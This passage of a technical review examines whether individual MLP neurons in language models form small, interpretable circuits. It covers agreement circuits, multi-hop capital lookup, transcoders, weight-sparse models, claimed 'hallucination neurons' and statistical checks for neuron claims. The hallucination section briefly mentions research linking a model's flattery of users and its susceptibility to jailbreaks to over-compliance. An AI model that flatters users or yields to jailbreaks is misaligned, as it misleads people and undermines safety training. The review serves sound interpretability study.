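The outcome was the logit difference between the two verb forms. They ranked nodes by attribution score on the training pairs, kept the top $k$, and measured faithfulness and completeness on the test pairs for many values of $k$. For comparison, they used existing SAEs with eight times as many features as the encoded vectors have dimensions.

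Circuits built from MLP hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP output coordinates, which earlier comparisons used. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden layer's privileged basis. This is plausible because a neuron's write vector usually has nonzero entries in nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving even one neuron's contribution exactly may take thousands of coordinates.

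With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits, but RelP removed this difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons brought both measures close to perfect, averaged over the four tasks. A prompt like "The secretaries near the cars" has over two million nodes, one for each neuron at each token position, so 200 is fewer than one in ten thousand. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, close in size to the SAE circuits. Widening the SAEs had little effect on the size of their circuits.

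These results show that researchers don't need an SAE to find a small set of units that controls agreement. The attention heads aren't included in the count of 200 neurons and keep running when the other neurons are ablated, so the results don't show that the 200 neurons compute agreement alone. The circuit also has far more connections than neurons. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to read.

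The agreement experiments compare neurons with SAEs, but circuit researchers also use transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* describes a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, so one can check whether each method recovers them. The average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 53% higher for the transcoder's vectors than for the SAE's. Performing as well as SAEs is therefore weaker evidence for neurons than performing as well as transcoders would be.

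### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which seems to need two steps. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had traced how a model answers this kind of question, using transcoders that span several layers, and found features for the intermediate step, Texas. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

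They scored neurons using RelP, with a zero reference and the sum of the five highest logits as the outcome. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of that sum. From these, they hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful, and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Descriptions of some members |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
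| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Texas | 2 | (only the group label) |
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital.

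The experimenters separately tested the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions of this kind. Its activation is negative on these prompts, and they multiplied it by factors from 0 to 2, so it never became positive. For most of the questions, at least one of these factors changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

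This is good evidence that one neuron can affect the choice between two sensible answers. Arora and colleagues also see it as evidence for a separate step that maps states to capitals. But the neuron could instead favour the names of capitals over the names of states after earlier layers have supplied both. One could test this by asking the model for the state's largest city, which also requires identifying the state but doesn't call for a capital.

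The evidence for the six groups is weaker. The experimenters picked 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions fit the explanation, and didn't measure how well those 23 would do alone. They also chose a separate factor for each group. A factor of −4 shifts an activation by five times its original size in the opposite direction, so a large effect may reflect the write vectors more than what the neurons normally do. The evidence would be stronger if random groups of equally active neurons seldom produced such fitting answers when the experimenters were equally free to choose each group's factor.

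They also excluded 12 neurons from these circuits for being active in every dataset and at many token positions. This makes the circuits easier to read, but a neuron that is always active can still be essential. In Yu and Ananiadou's experiments, removing two such neurons nearly destroyed Llama's ability to do arithmetic.

Arora and colleagues also searched for neurons whose attribution scores indicate the last digit of the sum, using 10,000 addition problems. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of 0.9 or more. They included a control that most searches for neurons lack, repeating the search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which a model has no obvious reason to calculate here. All the AUCs stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6, so a search of this size doesn't find convincing neurons for just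 any property of the sum.

### Small circuits of mixed neurons

A circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic. In the earlier example with three features in two neurons, features 2 and 3 both set neuron 1 to −½ and differ only in neuron 2. Suppose the task is to tell them apart. Replacing neuron 1 with its mean changes nothing, while replacing neuron 2 with its mean removes the whole difference. The circuit is neuron 2 alone, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, even though the layer is in superposition and the neuron responds to both features.

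Template tasks create this situation. The agreement prompts differ mainly in grammatical number, so a neuron that also responds to chemistry or place names will seem to respond only to number if those topics never come up. Some neurons in the agreement circuit look mixed. One that matters at "secretaries" has negative activations on English plural subjects and positive activations mostly on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Another is described as activating positively on the word "Times" and negatively on words that introduce a list.

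Descriptions can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One of the addition neurons indicates sums ending in 7, but its description is about years in texts about American presidents. Those years also end in 7, so the neuron may respond whenever a 7 comes next.

### Neurons inside learned features

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) followed up on Arora and colleagues' work by asking what transcoders add to a model's existing neurons. They compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' own weights.

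Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. This comparison needs one input direction for each neuron, but a gated neuron has two, one for the gate reading $g$ and one for the linear reading $u$. When $g$ is strongly positive, the activation is close to $gu$. By the formula for multiplying two numbers in the previous section, a large positive activation then goes with a large $g+u$, and a large negative one with a large $g-u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two cases as separate features of the same neuron.

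In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of transcoder features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, but they accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were rare in early layers. A neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, which suggests that the transcoder had learned to copy only the neuron's stronger activations.

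The other features were less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features, except at the largest size. At that size, only about 22,000 of a million features recurred. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting each sign separately. It is harder to argue that the model uses a feature as a unit when the feature depends on the random seed, though the feature may still describe something real.

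They also tested whether a few strong neurons could replace a whole MLP. Keeping only the most active neurons in each layer gave poor predictions. After they trained an extra matrix to adjust the output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders. The transcoders were still better at reconstructing the MLP's output, so some of what they reconstruct seems to have little effect on predictions. Because the extra matrix was trained partly to match the model's predictions, the comparison somewhat favours the neurons unless the transcoders receive the same adjustment.

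Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best-matching feature or neuron and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. The text contained the phrase in 76% of cases with transcoders and almost none with neurons. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers represent such phrases with combinations of polysemantic neurons.

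Neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most, but noticeably less consistent over their whole range of activation. A neuron's label may therefore be accurate when the neuron is most active but misleading at the moderate activations it has on an ordinary prompt, where most interventions start.

### Groups of neurons without a preset task

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from ten million varied texts. Shilov and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on these texts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting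 network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

They tested the groups on another ten million texts, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. A group passes if zeroing it changes the prediction substantially and the prediction barely changes when they keep the group and zero the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They always keep a few neurons that are important on over 20% of prompts.

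One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-active neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. Three of the four are also among the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues left out. This overlap confirms that these neurons are widely active, but also shows that a circuit may depend on them.

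The six neurons are largely redundant. With the rest of their layers silenced, removing any one of them left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. Keeping only the layer-14 neuron brought it down to 0.68. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time would have dismissed all six. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

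At least one group passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3% when a group had to account for 12 or more layers. Most groups concerned common phrases or the suppression of particular words, and only 3.7% concerned retrieval or computation. Small reusable groups of neurons therefore exist outside template tasks, but the search found none for about nine prompts in ten. Shilov and colleagues note that 10.3% isn't an upper limit, because they looked only at the last token and each clustering assigned a neuron to just one group.

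### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

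This constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would fill most of the zeros with nonzero numbers.

For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else in the model was fixed at its mean. When sparse and dense models had the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Gao and colleagues counted connections, but Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 is a number of neurons, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

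The clearest circuit closes quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which here include residual coordinates and parts of attention heads, and nine connections. One MLP neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, while another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal selects the matching mark.

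In another task, the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may use a similar method.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

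Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading systems. To partly work around this, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned mappings between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change back to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

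Even in the sparse models, some nodes that seemed to represent a single concept on a task responded to other things in the wider training data. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might solve this, or that a little superposition may be useful to a network.

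## Checking a claim about a neuron

When changing a neuron has a large effect, the neuron may do what its label says, or the effect may have a less interesting cause. Seven checks help to tell these cases apart. A researcher would usually run them in this order:

1. Compare the neuron with random neurons from the same layer that are about as active. This catches effects that any equally active neuron would have.
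2. Use prompts that played no part in the search. This catches neurons that fit only the search examples.
3. Test other tasks. This catches neurons that matter for everything, and labels that are too broad.
4. Measure fluency and general ability. This catches a broken model that looks like a changed behaviour.
5. Intervene in both directions. This catches damage that looks like control.
6. Change the neuron together with its likely substitutes. This catches effects that backups hide.
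7. Correct for the number of neurons searched. This catches neurons that came top by luck.

### Hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao and colleagues claimed to have found neurons associated with this behaviour. According to *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), Gao's team found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate, and that scaling those neurons' activations changed the model's behaviour. *H-Neurons* attributes hallucination, flattery of the user and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) to a single tendency to comply too readily.

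In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). The search has four steps.

1. Ask the model each question ten times, with some randomness in its answers.
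2. Keep the questions that it answers correctly every time, labelled "faithful", or never, labelled "hallucinated". Discard the rest.
3. Score how much each of the model's 348,160 hidden neurons contributes to its layer's output.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from these scores, and keep the neurons to which it gives a nonzero weight.

The classifier gives neuron $k$ a weight $\beta_k$ and minimises

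$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\sum_k |\beta_k|.$$

The second term, called an L1 penalty, drives most weights to exactly zero. In Gemma 3, this left nine neurons for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open. On held-out questions, the classifiers had AUCs of 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open. A few neurons can therefore predict the label, as the original paper claimed.

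Cavus and colleagues say that their results exceed the original ones, but they compare two different measures. They give the original results as accuracy gains of 11 to 15 percentage points over a baseline, and their own as AUC minus 0.5. Discarding every question with mixed answers also makes classification easier. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a question that the model declines to answer all ten times is labeled hallucinated. These neurons may therefore partly signal an unfamiliar question rather than a false statement.

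Cavus and colleagues began their replication with detection, and they also propose five tests for any claim that a small set of neurons is responsible for a behaviour. In the table, "overlap" is the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number in either set.

| Test | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Look for strongly correlated neurons outside the set | Over about 30% of the set has a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
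| Repeat the search on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Repeat it with a penalty on squared weights | Fewer than half of the neurons come up again | 0 to 25% |
| Intervene on random neurons from the same layers | They have a similar effect | Discussed below |
| Repeat the search on other datasets and models | Overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

### Matched random neurons

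Setting an almost inactive neuron to zero has little effect, so control neurons should come from the same layer as the tested neuron and have a similar average $|h_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert$, the length of the vector that a neuron adds. Step 3 of the hallucination search already measures nearly the same quantity, so matching on it would take little extra work. Cavus and colleagues matched only the layer, and Vaddi and Vaddi picked their controls uniformly at random.

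The next table gives the share of correct answers in Cavus and colleagues' intervention, which used 500 held-out questions and five random seeds. The last column is their random baseline, whose neurons were apparently also set to zero.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
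| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

One study of Gemma and MedGemma concludes that the selected neurons have a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but its significance test compares the intervention with the unchanged model, not with random neurons. In Gemma, intervening on the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and intervening on random ones lowered it by 1.4 points, a difference of about five questions in 500. In MedGemma, intervening on the selected neurons changed accuracy less than intervening on random ones.

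A single random set also gives little information about how much the effect varies between such sets. A better test is to draw, say, 99 matched sets and rank the selected neurons' effect among theirs. If it is larger than all 99, the chance of that happening by luck is one in a hundred.

### New prompts

Both papers measure their results on held-out questions, which rules out neurons that merely fit the search examples. But these questions come from the same dataset, so they don't test whether the results hold for other formats and styles. Another check is whether searching on each example separately finds the same neurons.

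*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study ranks the units by attribution score and takes the top 10% as that example's circuit. The units that appear in at least half of these circuits form the task's circuit. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

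$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit.

The study does this once with individual MLP neurons and once with larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). It uses two attribution methods, RelP and a form of integrated gradients.

| Units | Median reuse, integrated gradients | Median reuse, RelP |
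|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

In a model with 229,376 neurons, the fewest in the study, each example's circuit contains about 22,900 of them. At 3.9% reuse, only about 900 of those also belong to the task's circuit. This is still far more than chance, because if each circuit's neurons were picked at random, almost none would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. Larger components recur more easily because an MLP block can rank highly on every example even if different neurons inside it matter each time.

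Changing the attribution method also changes which neurons are identified. For the same task, the neuron circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.16. A researcher who reports a list of neurons should therefore say how much of it stays the same with different examples and a different search method.

### Other tasks

If a label such as "hallucination neuron" is accurate, the neuron should matter on other tasks wherever the model hallucinates, and much less where it doesn't.

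Vaddi and Vaddi tested the first prediction in April 2026. They trained classifiers like the one above in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They tested each classifier in every domain, using 1,000 questions per domain and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Classifiers trained on general knowledge scored between 0.510 and 0.634 in the other five domains. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, with AUCs of 0.698 and 0.722.

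The two researchers conclude that different kinds of hallucination involve different neurons. However, the task changes along with the subject. The finance task is to identify the sentiment of a news sentence, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong answer on either task counts as a hallucination, although many people would just call it a mistake.

This could also explain why some classifiers did worse than guessing. One trained on code had an AUC of 0.210 on moral judgement, and Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. But if a model says "yes" too often on code and "no" too often on moral judgement, a neuron that promotes "yes" would show the same pattern without having anything to do with hallucination.

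Classifiers transferred better between Cavus and colleagues' three datasets, all of factual questions, with AUCs from 0.626 to 0.868. But their overlap test shows that successful transfer doesn't imply that the same neurons are responsible. The TriviaQA and BioASQ searches had four neurons in common, and TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one. BioASQ and NQ-Open had none, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ.

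Given the overlap test, the evidence supports a signal that many neurons carry and that a classifier can read from different small samples of them, rather than one fixed set of hallucination neurons. A few neurons did recur, most notably neuron 4146 in layer 16, which also appeared in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for later experiments but haven't intervened on it alone.

Neither paper tests the second prediction, that the neurons matter less for other behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows how one could. It sets a task's circuit to zero and measures the loss of accuracy on that task, then subtracts the average loss on the same task when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed instead.

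| Units | Extra loss from own circuit, integrated gradients | Extra loss from own circuit, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Removing the heads and MLP blocks in another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing those in the task's own, because the circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were much more specific and hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But removing the neuron circuit for naming the recipient of an object didn't change accuracy at all, even on its own task.

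Neurons are specific to a task but seldom recur across examples, while heads and blocks have the opposite problem. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

### Fluency and general ability

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest reason to check for general damage. In each of 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting with the top-ranked neuron, they then set one more neuron at a time to zero until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

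Removing three neurons from Gemma 7B was enough to raise its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to $6.25 \times 10^{21}$. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 256,000, so the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, removing seven neurons was enough to make the model answer simple questions with strings of backslashes and score zero on seven benchmarks. Removing as many as 1,000 random neurons from models of this size did far less damage.

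These neurons easily pass the first two checks. Their effect is much larger than that of random neurons, and Qin and colleagues found the same ones with different kinds of text and in five languages. But a researcher who tested them only on hallucination could reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure. A model that outputs only backslashes makes no false statements and gives no right answers, so counting false statements would suggest that hallucination had been eliminated, while counting right answers would suggest that the model always hallucinates.

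Qin and colleagues don't make clear what they mean by a neuron. They identify each one by a layer and an index and place most of them in the MLP's down-projection, but don't say whether they mean its inputs, which are hidden neurons, or its outputs, which are coordinates. They can't be counting only hidden neurons, because they report more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, and Qwen2.5-72B has only about 2.4 million hidden neurons. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, also titled *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe three to ten neurons as about $10^{-8}$ of a model's total parameters. That would imply a total of 300 million to 1 billion, far fewer than the parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model. The collapse is strong evidence of general damage, but one can't cite it as a result about MLP hidden neurons.

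Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, report a similar collapse and do define "neuron". They count each row or column of a projection matrix as one, including those in attention, so Llama 3.1 8B has 1,245,184 neurons. They looked for neurons that were highly active on all four of their prompts: a general question, a maths problem, a coding task and a multilingual task. Setting 90 of these "keystone neurons" to zero in the instruction-tuned model reduced its scores on four benchmarks to zero, while setting 90 random neurons to zero barely changed them. Replacing the 90 activations with their averages also caused a collapse, so the effect wasn't just due to zero being an unusual value.

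Their results also show that perplexity alone can miss severe damage. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, but all four benchmark scores fell to zero. One of those benchmarks, MMLU, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. A researcher should therefore measure perplexity, run a few unrelated tasks and read some of the output.

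Yu and Ananiadou found general neurons while searching for gender bias, which shows that an ordinary search can pick out such neurons. Cavus and colleagues didn't test general ability, and they name testing it as the most important next step. The small drop in accuracy they measured could be mild general damage.

### Both directions

If a neuron promotes hallucination, suppressing it should raise accuracy and amplifying it should lower accuracy. Cavus and colleagues found that suppression and amplification each lowered accuracy in both models. One would expect this result from disturbing any part of the model that does something useful, though they take it as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role in hallucination. Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons are an extreme case of the same pattern, since scaling them either up or down quickly lowered performance.

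The way Cavus and colleagues selected the neurons may have contributed to this. They kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so the set can include neurons that are more active when the answer is right as well as neurons that are more active when it is wrong. Setting both kinds to zero together could change accuracy in either direction. Separating the neurons by the sign of their weight would give a clear prediction for each group.

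Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the activations to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them lowered it by 0.06. Both changes are the opposite of what would be expected if the neurons caused hallucination, but neither is distinguishable from zero. The 0.19-point change is about seven answers out of 3,600. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but not useful for controlling it. They add that the original experiments measured excessive compliance rather than factual accuracy, so the neurons might still influence compliance.

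Setting a neuron to more than one value can also suggest how it works. Llama 3.3 70B normally has a perplexity of 5.5. Setting Qin and colleagues' seven neurons to zero raised it to 3.9 million, but reversing the signs of their activations raised it only to 26. The size of these activations therefore seems to matter more than their sign. This may be because the neurons, like entropy neurons, act through the length of the residual stream vector, which barely depends on the sign of their activations.

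### Likely substitutes

The L1 penalty tends to pick one neuron almost arbitrarily from a group of similar ones. Suppose two neurons always have the same score and the classifier needs a combined weight of 2 on them.

| Weights | L1 penalty | Penalty on squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in all three rows, so a little noise in the data can decide which neuron the search reports. The penalty on squared weights is lowest when the neurons share the weight equally. Cavus and colleagues therefore repeated the search with this second penalty, and the small agreement between the two searches suggests that the selected neurons have many near-equivalents. The result for resampled data also suggests this. On TriviaQA, two sets of ten neurons had an overlap of 0.47, which means they shared only six or seven.

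Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers with different random seeds and got the same average overlap, 0.467. They took this moderate agreement as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal, which can be true even if the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary.

Two neurons that are interchangeable for a classifier may affect the model differently, because they can be active on the same questions but have write vectors that point in different directions. Correlation therefore only identifies candidates, which can be tested in three runs: one that zeroes the selected neurons, one that zeroes their correlated partners, and one that zeroes both groups. If zeroing either group alone has little effect but zeroing both has a large one, the groups are backups for each other. If zeroing both still has little effect, the neurons may only reflect something that the model computes elsewhere.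 Each run needs a control that zeroes the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Nobody has reported this experiment for hallucination neurons. Cavus and colleagues propose correlated neurons as a stronger control but leave it for later work. Until someone runs the experiment, Vaddi and Vaddi's null result could mean either that the neurons have no causal role or that other neurons compensate for them, including later ones that respond through self-repair.

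### Correcting for the search

Testing each of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons at the usual 5% level would produce about 17,400 false positives if none had any effect. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests and accepts only p-values below about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $j$ for which

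$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q.$$

It then accepts the first $j$ results, which keeps the expected share of false positives among them at or below $q$ under standard assumptions about how the tests are related.

For neurons, it is often better to repeat the whole search with the labels shuffled. Any neurons it then finds are false positives, so the best result from each shuffled search shows how well a search can do by luck. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each of their 60 classifiers on shuffled data 20 times, and 57 remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The correction accounts for testing 60 classifiers, and the retraining accounts for the choice of neurons within each one. This supports the claim that the neurons predict hallucination. But with only 20 shuffles, the usual formula can't give a p-value below 1/21 (about 0.048), so the test can't separate strong results from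 marginal ones.

A correction also depends on the definition of chance. Cavus and colleagues calculate that the odds of TriviaQA and BioASQ sharing four neurons by chance are about 2 in $10^{17}$, assuming that each search picks neurons at random from the whole model. But the search may tend to select neurons whose activation varies a lot regardless of the label. Two searches for unrelated properties, such as question length, might then also share several neurons. The overlap between such searches would be a fairer baseline.

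### Matching the evidence to the claim

A researcher needs more of these checks to support a claim about causation or meaning than one about prediction. Someone who only wants to detect hallucinations, for example, can ignore substitutes, because any neuron that predicts well on new data will do.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Changing the neuron changes the output | On new prompts, a larger effect than matched random neurons have |
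| Necessity | The behaviour depends on the neuron | Removing the neuron stops the behaviour, even when other neurons are free to compensate, and general ability survives |
| Sufficiency | The neuron can produce the behaviour by itself | Giving it a value that it normally reaches produces the behaviour on prompts where it would otherwise be absent |
| Specificity | The neuron matters for this behaviour and little else | The same intervention has little effect on other tasks and ordinary text |
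| Meaning | The neuron represents what its label says | Its activation follows the concept across varied text and over its whole range, raising and lowering it have opposite and predicted effects, and narrower or broader labels fit less well |
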